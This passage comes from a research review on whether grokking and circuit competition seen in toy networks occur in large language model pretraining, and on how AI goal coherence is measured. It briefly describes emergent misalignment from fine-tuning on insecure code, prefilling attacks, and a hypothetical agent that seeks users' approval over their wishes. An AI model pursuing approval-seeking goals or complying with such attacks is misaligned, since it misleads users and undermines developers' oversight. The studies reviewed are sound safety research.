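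### What weight decay does in large models

In single-pass training, weight decay seems to act mainly by changing how far each update moves the model. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained language models with 124 million weights. Even without weight decay, the loss was almost the same on training text and unseen text, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still led to a lower training loss. They traced this to the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) divided by the norm of the weights. An update of size 0.1 changes weights with a norm of 10 by 1%, but weights with a norm of 20 by only 0.5%. When they adjusted the learning rate of a model without weight decay to match the effective learning rate of a model with it, the two models' losses followed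 the same course. Weight decay also prevented training from breaking down when the computer stored numbers at low precision.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more precisely on models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. In all 26 comparisons between runs with the same effective learning rate but different learning rates and weight sizes, the average difference in loss was below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one set-up made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. After they adapted its learning rate, a run without weight decay also closely followed a run with the usual weight decay of 0.1.

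Even if adjusting the learning rate can match weight decay's effect on loss, weight decay may still mainly decide between circuits, because two models can have the same loss and different circuits. Han and colleagues found that models pretrained with more weight decay learned better during later fine-tuning, sometimes even when their pretraining loss was slightly worse. In the heavily trained billion-weight model, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

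Weight decay also reduced the rank of the model's attention matrices, which is roughly the number of independent patterns they can use. At a weight decay of 1.0, the rank of one type of matrix fell by about half, but at 0.1, the setting most known training runs use, the matrices stayed close to full rank. Weight decay therefore pushes language models towards compact structure, but the effect appears weak at the usual setting.

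Han and colleagues also measured memorisation. The gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text shrank steadily with stronger weight decay, as we would expect from the efficiency theory. But the cause may be simpler. They cite work showing that, with the usual optimiser, a model's weights behave like a moving average of past updates, and stronger weight decay shortens the period the average covers. The model may then forget individual passages sooner, whether or not a general circuit replaces what it had memorised.

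Repeating data makes weight decay more important again. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that weight decay slowed convergence and gave no benefit when models with a billion weights saw 96 billion tokens once, but improved the final results when they saw 1 billion tokens 96 times. Kim and colleagues repeated a corpus of 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. They expect repetition to matter more because the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%.

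So the toy conditions may return, but only partly. The largest models in that study did best with just 8 passes through the data, and the researchers measured loss and test performance without looking for competing circuits. The strength of weight decay is also hard to compare across networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a toy transformer grokked fastest with a weight decay of 5.0, while a simpler network with a different optimiser did so at 0.001. Because the same value can have such different effects, we cannot infer from language models' usual setting of 0.1 how much weaker the pressure is in their training.

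### Grokking without weight decay

The theory could still carry over if some other pressure has the same effect as weight decay. In toy networks, whether grokking requires weight decay depends on the set-up. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that, with standard training on addition modulo 31, none of five runs without weight decay grokked within 15,000 passes through the data, while every run with a moderate amount did. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, which used addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 90% did at a setting of 0.1, and none did at 1.0, where the penalty was too strong.

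*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many failures to grok to rounding errors. Once a network answers every training example correctly, most of each update enlarges the logits. Eventually the right answer's logit is so far ahead, by about 17 with 32-bit numbers, that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and the network stops learning from the right answer, sometimes before it has made any progress on unseen examples.

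Weight decay may help networks grok simply by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. In one experiment, researchers replaced the formula that turns logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. In another, they removed the part of each update that only enlarges the logits, and the networks generalised without the usual delay. Keeping the logits small matters much less in a language model, which is rarely certain enough about the next token for large logits to stop it learning.

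*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which the general solution wins because it fits the data better. Each example contains one weak feature that always predicts the correct label and hundreds of noise features that match some labels by chance. The model fits the noise quickly and learns the useful feature slowly. If there are fewer noise features than examples, the noise cannot account for every label, so the useful feature continues to lower the prediction loss until it dominates. If there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit every label and the model stays at chance on new examples.

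Weight decay is unnecessary in this model and can do harm. The useful feature ends up with a strength of

1 − α/(s × q), or zero if this is negative,

where α is the strength of weight decay, s is the strength of the signal, and q is the share of the variation in the labels that noise cannot explain. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. At α = 0.001, a signal of strength 0.1 ends at 0.9, which is enough for 95% accuracy on new examples. A signal of strength 0.01 ends at zero, so the model never learns to use it. This kind of competition is closer to language modelling than the efficiency theory is, because it does not need two circuits that fit the data equally well.

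Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with penalties that favour either sparse weights (mostly zeros) or low-rank weights. The networks grokked, and under the sparse penalty the ordinary weight norm rose as they generalised. In their theory, any penalty can produce grokking if it favours a property that the generalising solution has.

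Which of two circuits is penalised more depends on how the penalty is calculated. Suppose one circuit has a single weight of 4 and its rival has nine weights of 1. Weight decay sums the squares of the weights, so it penalises the first circuit more (16 versus 9). A common sparsity penalty sums their absolute values, so it penalises the second more (9 versus 4). To predict which circuit a frontier model will keep, one would have to know which pressures act on it and how strong they are.

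Even where weight size matters, it may affect only when grokking happens. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) fixed the weight norm of toy networks at chosen levels throughout training. The networks grokked at every level, but over the main range, a 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the delay. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network to a standard size, altered this relationship. Nearly all language models have such steps. When one directly follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights barely changes the result, so a circuit's output relative to its weight size no longer clearly measures its efficiency.

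Varma and colleagues suggest that several pressures add up, which would explain why grokking slows but does not always disappear without weight decay. This is plausible, and some continuing pressure may also be needed to keep the general solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a network trained without weight decay grokked and later stopped generalising, while one with a little weight decay remained stable. But if the other pressures are unknown, the theory can explain why a general circuit won after the fact but cannot predict that it will win.

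### Many circuits in limited room

Varma and colleagues point out that their definition of efficiency becomes less clear in realistic models. In modular addition, each circuit can answer every training example alone, so researchers can compare how large each circuit's weights need to be. A language model does well only by combining many families of circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. None of these predicts text perfectly by itself, so there is no common level of performance at which to compare the size of their weights.

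The sharp switch in modular addition depends on a gap between memorising and generalising circuits. Language probably also has intermediate solutions that fill much of this gap. Between storing a sentence and learning a general rule of grammar, a model might learn common phrases, then templates with blanks, then rules that cover only frequent cases. Training could replace each with something slightly more general, so performance would improve gradually.

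Circuits also face constraints other than weight size. Varma and colleagues mention limited capacity in the channels that carry information through a network, and interference between circuits. A circuit with small weights could still be at a disadvantage if it interferes with many others. Circuits could still compete in frontier models, but the most efficient circuit by their definition might not win.

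A result from Kim and colleagues suggests how useful mechanisms might displace each other without any memorising. They averaged the outputs of three separately trained models with 300 million weights each. The average predicted unseen text better than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data. Their explanation, taken from earlier theory, is that when several features of the data are each good enough to make predictions, a single network tends to learn only one, and different networks learn different ones. They did not look inside the models for these features, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, chance plays a large part in which features a model keeps, since varying either the starting weights or the order of the data gave most of the benefit of averaging.

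The effect of chance on training is harder to study at the frontier. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the point where an ability emerges, runs with different random seeds can fall into separate groups with different internal mechanisms. Researchers can repeat a toy experiment 200 times to see how often each outcome occurs, but a developer who trains one very large model sees only one outcome.

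### From right answers to rewards

A passage of text, unlike a modular addition problem, has many reasonable continuations, and two circuits will usually assign them different probabilities. The prediction loss can then favour one circuit directly. This modifies the theory without refuting it, because circuits can still displace one another, but the outcome depends more on the quality of their predictions and less on the size of their weights.

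Reinforcement learning changes the process further, because the model's own behaviour produces the examples it learns from. Suppose that it uses strategy B with probability p and strategy A the rest of the time. If their average rewards are r_B and r_A, the basic form of reinforcement learning shifts the model towards B at a rate proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (r_B − r_A).

When the model uses both strategies equally often, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. When it tries B once in a thousand attempts, p × (1 − p) is about 0.001, so learning is 250 times slower for the same difference in reward. If training includes only a few hundred attempts, the model may never try B. A better strategy can therefore lose because it starts out rare, much as an early lead determined which circuit formed in the Markov-chain experiments.

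The concept of a critical dataset size does not apply here because there is no fixed dataset. An agent that learns to search for files before editing them will encounter different situations from one that edits immediately, so the two will learn from different data. In long tasks where the reward comes only at the end, an update after a successful attempt strengthens the unhelpful steps along with the helpful ones, and separating the two takes many attempts.

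In one way, though, reinforcement learning resembles the toy case more than text prediction does. An agent can earn the full reward on a task, and several internal mechanisms might earn it equally well. The reward would then not favor any of them, and weaker influences, such as weight decay or the initial weights, could determine which one develops.

### Starting from a trained model

Developers train an agent's goals into a model that has already learned to predict writing by many kinds of people, and so already represents many characters and values. One of the three ingredients of grokking is that the general circuit is learned more slowly, and pretraining could reverse this. A broad disposition such as helpfulness may already exist and need only strengthening, while a narrow habit for an unfamiliar task might have to be learned from scratch.

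Earlier training can also make a network generalise worse on a new task than a network that starts from random weights, an effect called primacy bias. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) suggest that overcoming this bias involves the same process as grokking, because in both cases the network has to replace its existing internal features with more useful ones.

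Their remedy is to raise the effective learning rate again partway through training. This could trigger grokking at any point in a transformer's training on addition modulo 117. It also improved generalisation in image classifiers whose training data grew over time, and in reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that one finding from grokking applies more widely. But the finding concerns when a network can change its features, not which features will replace the old ones.

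Weight decay may also matter indirectly. In experiments by Han and colleagues, models pretrained with more weight decay adapted better to twelve later tasks, one of which was safety training. The amount of weight decay in pretraining might therefore affect how readily post-training can change an agent's dispositions, even if it did not determine which circuits formed during pretraining. The experiments measured performance and did not examine goals.

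### How far the theory carries over

The best argument for transfer is that the notions Varma and colleagues expect to carry over (circuits, efficiency and speed of learning) are very general. Gradient descent will strengthen some mechanisms more than others depending on how well they fit the data, how efficient they are and how early they form. This doesn't require modular arithmetic or any particular penalty.

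At least one prediction follows from several explanations: training on more distinct examples should favour general solutions over memorised ones. In the efficiency theory, memorising becomes less efficient as examples are added. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues would say that the data determine the general representation more fully, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model, noise can no longer explain all the labels. The Markov-chain transformers also formed the more general circuit first when they trained on more chains. Since this prediction does not depend on which explanation is correct, it is more likely than the others to hold in frontier models.

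The case against applying toy results to frontier models is that the ideas transfer more easily than the predictions. Varma and colleagues could test their theory because they could measure the size of the weights, count the training examples and compare circuits that performed equally well. In a frontier model, researchers do not know which training pressures matter most, and if their theory lets them appeal to fit, efficiency or speed, they can explain almost any result afterwards.

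The prediction about distinct examples has a further limitation for goals, because it compares a general rule with memorised answers, and an agent's possible goals may all be general. An agent that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to win their approval might behave identically on every training task. More tasks of the same kind would not separate them.

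## Signs of circuit competition in large language models

Developers of some open language models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers have used these checkpoints to look for signs of circuit competition in real pretraining. Most of these studies compare what a model can do at different checkpoints, while a few track the mechanisms inside it.

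### Memorising first, generalising later

Grokking is harder to identify in pretraining than in a toy experiment, because researchers train the model to predict text but test it on other tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) therefore defines memorising and generalising separately. It studies ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. The model's layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them.

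They counted a training passage as memorised from step t* if, at every checkpoint from then on,

loss(t) ≤ ε and |loss(t) − final loss| ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small thresholds. In other words, the model predicted the passage well and its loss had stopped changing. To measure generalisation, they gave each checkpoint some light training in following instructions and then tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry.

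The model memorised different passages at very different times. Its test scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised many passages, and mathematics and code required far more than the two question-answering domains. Li and colleagues found no global grokking, because the model did not memorise most of its data at one time or later improve on most tests at once.

They then looked for grokking in smaller groups of data. They grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it began to get them consistently right, then matched passage groups to question groups with similar content. In the mathematics groups, test accuracy rose some time after training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

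The result is weaker than it sounds. OLMoE saw most passages only about once, so a passage could count as memorised before the model had trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The way they sorted the test questions also makes it almost inevitable that each group's accuracy will rise, though it does not determine how long after memorisation the rise comes.

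The changes inside the model are more informative. The researchers listed the experts each passage went through, layer by layer, and counted the edits needed to turn one passage's list into another's. At first, nearly all passages took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorised passages and converged again after the loss levelled off, most steeply in the early layers. The choice of experts also became more consistent from one layer to the next. Test accuracy correlated with the differences between routes at −0.93 to −0.98 and with consistency at 0.92 to 0.99.

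These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Still, converging routes suggest that the model came to share computations across related passages, as it would if general circuits replaced stored answers. The measurements do not identify any circuits, so they cannot show that one gained influence by displacing another.

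Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise this approach because the extra instruction training makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights, on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences, such as one with "this sketch", to incorrect ones, such as one with "this sketches". They counted an example as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text.

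For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy on unexposed examples later than on exposed ones, by 100 to 900 training steps. In 13 of 14 comparisons, this lag was longer than at least 95% of the lags from 1,000 random divisions of the examples into groups of the same sizes.

This is better evidence that exposure matters, but it does not show that a general circuit replaced a memorising one. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn to handle common words sooner without storing whole phrases. The random groups do not control for this. An example also counted as exposed if its phrase first appeared after the model had reached 80% accuracy. The five patterns are weak evidence of how common such lags are, because the researchers chose them from 67 for having a measurable transition and dropped a sixth that showed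 no lag.

Language models may memorise text while they are learning basic grammar, rather than before. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that fully trained models from Pythia, an open family with many published checkpoints, can recite word for word. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the version with a billion weights already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly, and its score on a grammar benchmark had levelled off at about the same time.

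Eichin and colleagues also estimated how updates from other training data and from weight decay changed the model's loss on each passage. Both tended to raise the loss on memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the corpus, so the model apparently needed repeated exposure to keep them memorised. The other data had little effect on memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer.

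This resembles the toy experiments, in which weight decay gradually removes memorised answers that the data no longer reinforce. But the pressure was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favoured memorisation on average. The estimates also come from simulated updates, because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's full state. And updates from other data can overwrite a memory without building a general circuit to replace it.

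### Sudden switches during pretraining

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much larger changes in much bigger models. They tested checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), on prompts where a shallow pattern suggests one answer and general reasoning gives another.

| Test | Example | Shallow answer | General answer |
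|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Film reviews with their labels reversed, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Calculations with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth or plausibility | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year | False | True |
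| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona questions | About 90 to 100 everyday facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | None set in advance | The doctor's name |

As training continued, the models repeatedly switched between shallow and general answers rather than giving steadily more general ones. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. On the successive-answers test, the 32-billion-weight OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The fall and recovery took less than 2% as many tokens as the model had already trained on. Both model families showed mode-hopping.

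In one of the persona tests, the everyday facts described Adolf Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the same OLMo3 model identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The model could therefore work out who the person was without reliably using that to recall other facts. The test had only five questions, each asked 200 times, so a different result on one or two could change the score a lot.

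Larger models gave the general answer more often. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining and mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The 32-billion-parameter model did better, but its scores could still collapse suddenly. Larger models also use more computing power per token, and they had no advantage at equal computing power, so size may not be the whole explanation.

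The results don't support the idea that the whole model switches modes at once. On the flipped-answers test, the correlation between a checkpoint's scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and between film reviews and topic labels it was close to zero. Scores were strongly correlated only when the researchers paraphrased the same examples. Correlations were higher in larger models, so their switches may be less specific to one task.

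#### Effects that last through later training

Mode-hopping also affected what models learned from further training. Training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave harmfully in many other contexts, which is called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo3 checkpoints on such code and measured how likely each was to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband. The same training made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining.

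Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's internal link between insecure code and bad behaviour may break and re-form. This is plausible, but they did not examine the link. The cases where models became slightly safer are also weaker evidence than the cases of clear harm, since a small measured effect can be positive or negative by chance.

They then asked whether their tests could help developers choose a better checkpoint. They picked one OLMo3 checkpoint with consistently high scores, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one with low scores, at 4.9 trillion. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue.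 The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the one from the end of pretraining.

This makes it harder to dismiss the original tests as trick questions. Still, the main comparison is between two checkpoints of one model, which the researchers chose because their scores differed. They tried a few more checkpoints nearby, and the earlier of the original two remained the best. But showing how reliably the tests predict later performance would take comparisons across many training runs.

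### What could cause the switches

Wen and colleagues tested several less interesting explanations. The models' scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so they were not unstable on every test. Training had not stopped too early, since the models had seen 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size. Trouble with answer formats cannot explain most of the results, because every test except the persona questions compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

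Accuracy might also exaggerate a gradual change, as it can in modular addition, so the researchers plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. This measure switched too.

That check leaves some doubt, because a small change in logits can also produce a large change in probabilities. If two mechanisms are nearly equal in strength, a modest change in either one could therefore produce a large switch. Plotting the logits would show how far the balance had moved.

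The switches might also come from an unstable optimiser that keeps jumping between nearby solutions. When Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more step, its answers barely changed, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it. These results are evidence against jumps from one step to the next, but not against slower drift. The checkpoints at 81% and 0% were 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,000 steps even at 10 million tokens per step.

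#### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues favour another explanation, in which general circuits compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones that formed early in training, and the data in each stretch of pretraining may decide which circuits win. In a blog version from May 2026, they described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". In the September version, they describe the modes as different kinds of computation. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the experiments measured answers rather than circuits.

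The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which researchers continued training an OLMo3 checkpoint on data that had favoured either shallow or general answers on the successive-answers test in the original run. The model kept switching between the two kinds of answer when the data was chosen at random, but with the selected data its behaviour became more stable and moved in the intended direction. Data can therefore influence which kind of answer the model gives, at least on this test.

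But the original training data were randomly shuffled, so two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have had nearly the same composition. If small random differences between them were enough to reverse the model's answers, the mechanisms must have been almost evenly balanced, which could happen without any shortage of capacity.

The speed of the recovery also makes it unlikely that the model lost its general circuit altogether. Its scores on ordinary mathematics problems stayed steady, so it could presumably still work out 68 − 60 when it scored 0% on the successive-answers test. The influence of the number pattern on its answer, relative to that of the calculation, probably changed. The two circuits would still be competing to influence the output, but neither need have taken over the other's weights.

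The efficiency theory suggests that checkpoints that generalise better should contain simpler solutions. Wen and colleagues tested several measures of complexity, based on the model's internal activity and on its gradients. Most had an average correlation with generalisation of 0.35 to 0.56 at their best layer, but a random measure also reached about 0.4 when its best layer was chosen. Checkpoints that generalised well could be simple or complex. None of these is a measure of circuit efficiency, so the results do not refute the theory, but they do not support using simplicity to predict which mechanism will win in a large model.

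### Following the mechanisms

To establish that circuits compete, researchers have to track the circuits themselves. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this for a simple language skill. Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". At training step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million weights chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, well below chance. Its general loss was still falling, and it later learned to answer almost perfectly. Nine other training runs also had a period of below-chance accuracy.

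The researchers traced the early errors to a set of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. These heads copied the repeated name, John. Replacing their output with an average from sentences without a repeated name shifted the model's preference towards Mary. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read, the heads' output changed to match, which shows that they were copying a name rather than just favouring John.

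In the fully trained model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the share of its attention on that name's second mention rose from less than 1% to 85%. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. Across three model sizes, the same procedure closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the right name.

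These experiments show two mechanisms in a real pretraining run pushing the output in opposite directions, and the balance shifts as one develops. But this competition differs from the one in modular addition, where both circuits fit the training data. Here, copying gives the wrong answer, so the prediction loss itself favours a head that counteracts it. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. They found related reversals in larger Pythia models and two other model families, but established the full account only for Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

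A mechanism can also change with little effect on behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models match verbs to subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Ten models, each with 410 million weights, learned this within the first 2% of training, reaching a median accuracy of 97%, which fell to 92% by the end. Meanwhile, the circuits usually shrank, and the attention heads that carried the information often changed.

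In the billion-weight model, two heads in layer 15 did most of this work early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the neurons that detected whether the subject was plural stayed in use and gradually began sending their information through the new head. The two routes therefore shared parts, as the two strategies did in Singh and colleagues' character-labelling task. Yao and colleagues note that the change resembles grokking but do not explain its cause. They suggest that the early, diffuse circuit may serve as a scaffold that helps the later one form.

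Researchers could use the same methods to test the capacity explanation for mode-hopping. They have already found attention heads that continue sequences such as 1, 2, 3, and others that carry a task inferred from examples. They could measure how much each type contributes at the three OLMo3 checkpoints where accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and then recovered. If the two types compete, the sequence heads' contribution to the answer, relative to the task heads', should be largest at the middle checkpoint. Researchers could then transplant weights from the recovered model to find which change restores the right answers. To show that the two types compete for capacity, they would also need evidence that strengthening one mechanism takes away weights or internal signals that the other depends on.

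### What a grokked circuit can do elsewhere

Even if general circuits win in large models, they may be useful only for the material they were trained on. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this with small transformers that reuse layer weights at several depths. The models learned 40,000 invented facts and had to combine pairs of them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, a model should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. In training, the models saw every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combined question.

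A model trained in the usual way answered its training questions perfectly after about 100,000 steps, but needed around a million to combine the held-back facts reliably. By then, its middle layers represented the linking person, Michelle in this example, before it produced the answer. When training questions paired each held-back fact with an ordinary one, the model formed the same kind of circuit within 300,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that the model developed this method early for the well-practised facts and took longer to extend it to the others, rather than learning a new way of reasoning during the long delay.

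They also found what they call fake grokking. When they added training only on facts used in the second step, accuracy on the held-back combinations still rose late, but the model did not reliably identify the linking person as an intermediate step. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a particular general circuit has formed, which is another reason to be cautious about the behavioural evidence from OLMoE and the small grammar models.

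The researchers then taught the models 2,000 new facts. A model with the general circuit could quickly combine a new fact with an old one if the new fact came first. If the new fact came second, the model found the linking person but failed to give the answer. The models with fake grokking learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones when the new fact came first. The general circuit therefore transferred only in part, and the result may not apply to ordinary language models, which have separate weights in each layer.

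### How far this supports the second premise

The second premise is that the process seen in toy networks also occurs when developers train frontier models. The evidence best supports the weaker claim that, during real pretraining, different mechanisms can influence the same answer and their relative influence can change while the overall loss falls smoothly. The Pythia experiments show this directly for a few language skills. Mode-hopping suggests that something similar happens in models with tens of billions of weights, even after trillions of tokens.

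The evidence is much weaker for the part of the toy theory that predicts which circuit will win. None of these studies shows that weight decay made a more efficient general circuit replace a memorising one. The toy theory also suggests that the balance will settle while the data stay the same, but in OLMo3 it kept reversing on randomly shuffled data. These open models are smaller or less capable than today's frontier models, and the studies did not follow circuits through reinforcement learning, where developers do much of their work on an agent's behaviour.

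Almost all of the evidence concerns skills such as grammar, arithmetic and recalling facts. Even the persona questions test whether a model can connect facts about someone else, not which outcomes the model tends to bring about. The insecure-code and prefilling experiments come closer to measuring goals because they measure harmful answers, but a model can give harmful answers without pursuing any particular outcome across situations.

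Mode-hopping also happens between checkpoints, as training changes the weights. A deployed agent normally runs on one checkpoint with fixed weights, so these switches don't show that it would change its behaviour from one task to the next. They suggest that where developers stop pretraining could affect an agent's dispositions, but two agents built from different checkpoints could behave differently while each remained consistent.

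## What coherent goals are and how they are measured

An agent can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another, so a measurement of goal coherence depends on which kind of consistency the researcher is looking for. Writers use the word "coherence" for at least four things:

1. The agent's preferences form a consistent ranking, without cycles.
2. The ranking stays the same across contexts and wordings.
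3. The agent pursues the same outcomes steadily over time.
4. A single internal source produces the agent's motivation.

Goal coherence covers an agent's ranking of outcomes, how stable that ranking is, and how steadily the agent pursues it. Whether the agent's motivation has a single source is a separate question about mechanisms, and circuit competition would bear most directly on that question.

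### Four kinds of coherence

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has cyclic preferences. If they would pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better, after three swaps they would have the drink they started with and three fewer pennies. When an agent can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences contain no cycles, a utility function can represent those preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

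Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry notes that many think it need not. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without creating a contradiction, such as a cycle.

Stability across contexts is harder to define because preferences can change with context for good reasons. Someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains is still consistent. To test stability, researchers have to vary things that should make no difference, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options.

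To pursue a goal steadily, an agent must keep its priorities stable over time as well as rank its options well at each moment. A person who takes up a new cause every month may rank their options clearly on any given day and still finish nothing.

All three can hold for someone with more than one source of motivation. Suppose a doctor wants both to help her patients and to be at home with her children. She goes in whenever a life is at risk and never otherwise. Her choices have no cycles, do not depend on how the hospital words its request, and stay the same for years, but her two strong concerns conflict whenever the hospital calls. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who have several priorities like this. In their model, forcing such people to pick one of two options can distort their answers, and letting them report indecision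 can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want.

A thermostat set to 20°C has a single source of "motivation" but hardly any goal. One simple mechanism produces all its behavior, and for years it acts as if it ranked temperatures by their distance from 20°C. But a candle under its sensor can leave the house cold, and it can warm a room only by switching on the heating. Pursuing a goal takes more flexibility than that. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option is coherent in an even emptier way. Its choices never form a cycle, but rewording an option can reverse them.

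| Example | Ranking without cycles | Stable across contexts and wordings | Steady over time | Single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only while its sensor reads the room correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabetical program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a new cause each month | Yes, within a month | Yes, within a month | No | Possibly |

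The thermostat also shows that coherence does not require much capability. An engineer who can build anything but abandons each project for the next idea is highly capable but not coherent. In experiments, low capability is easy to mistake for incoherence, because a model that misunderstands the options will choose erratically regardless of its preferences.

Coherent goals need not be good. A fanatic can have more coherent goals than a kind person who struggles to weigh one friend's needs against another's.

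### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders to estimate the probability that a model prefers one outcome to the other.

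They then fitted a utility function that allows for some variation in the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in utility into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. With equal averages, it should choose each outcome half the time.

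The fitted functions predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and cycles were rarer. Three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held out from fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

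The cycle rate does not by itself distinguish contradictory preferences from weak ones. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking of three outcomes but follows it in each comparison only with probability q. The chance that its three answers form a cycle is q × (1 − q), which is 25% at q = 0.5, 9% at q = 0.9 and about 1% at q = 0.99. Cycles could therefore become rarer simply because larger models answer more decisively, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences.

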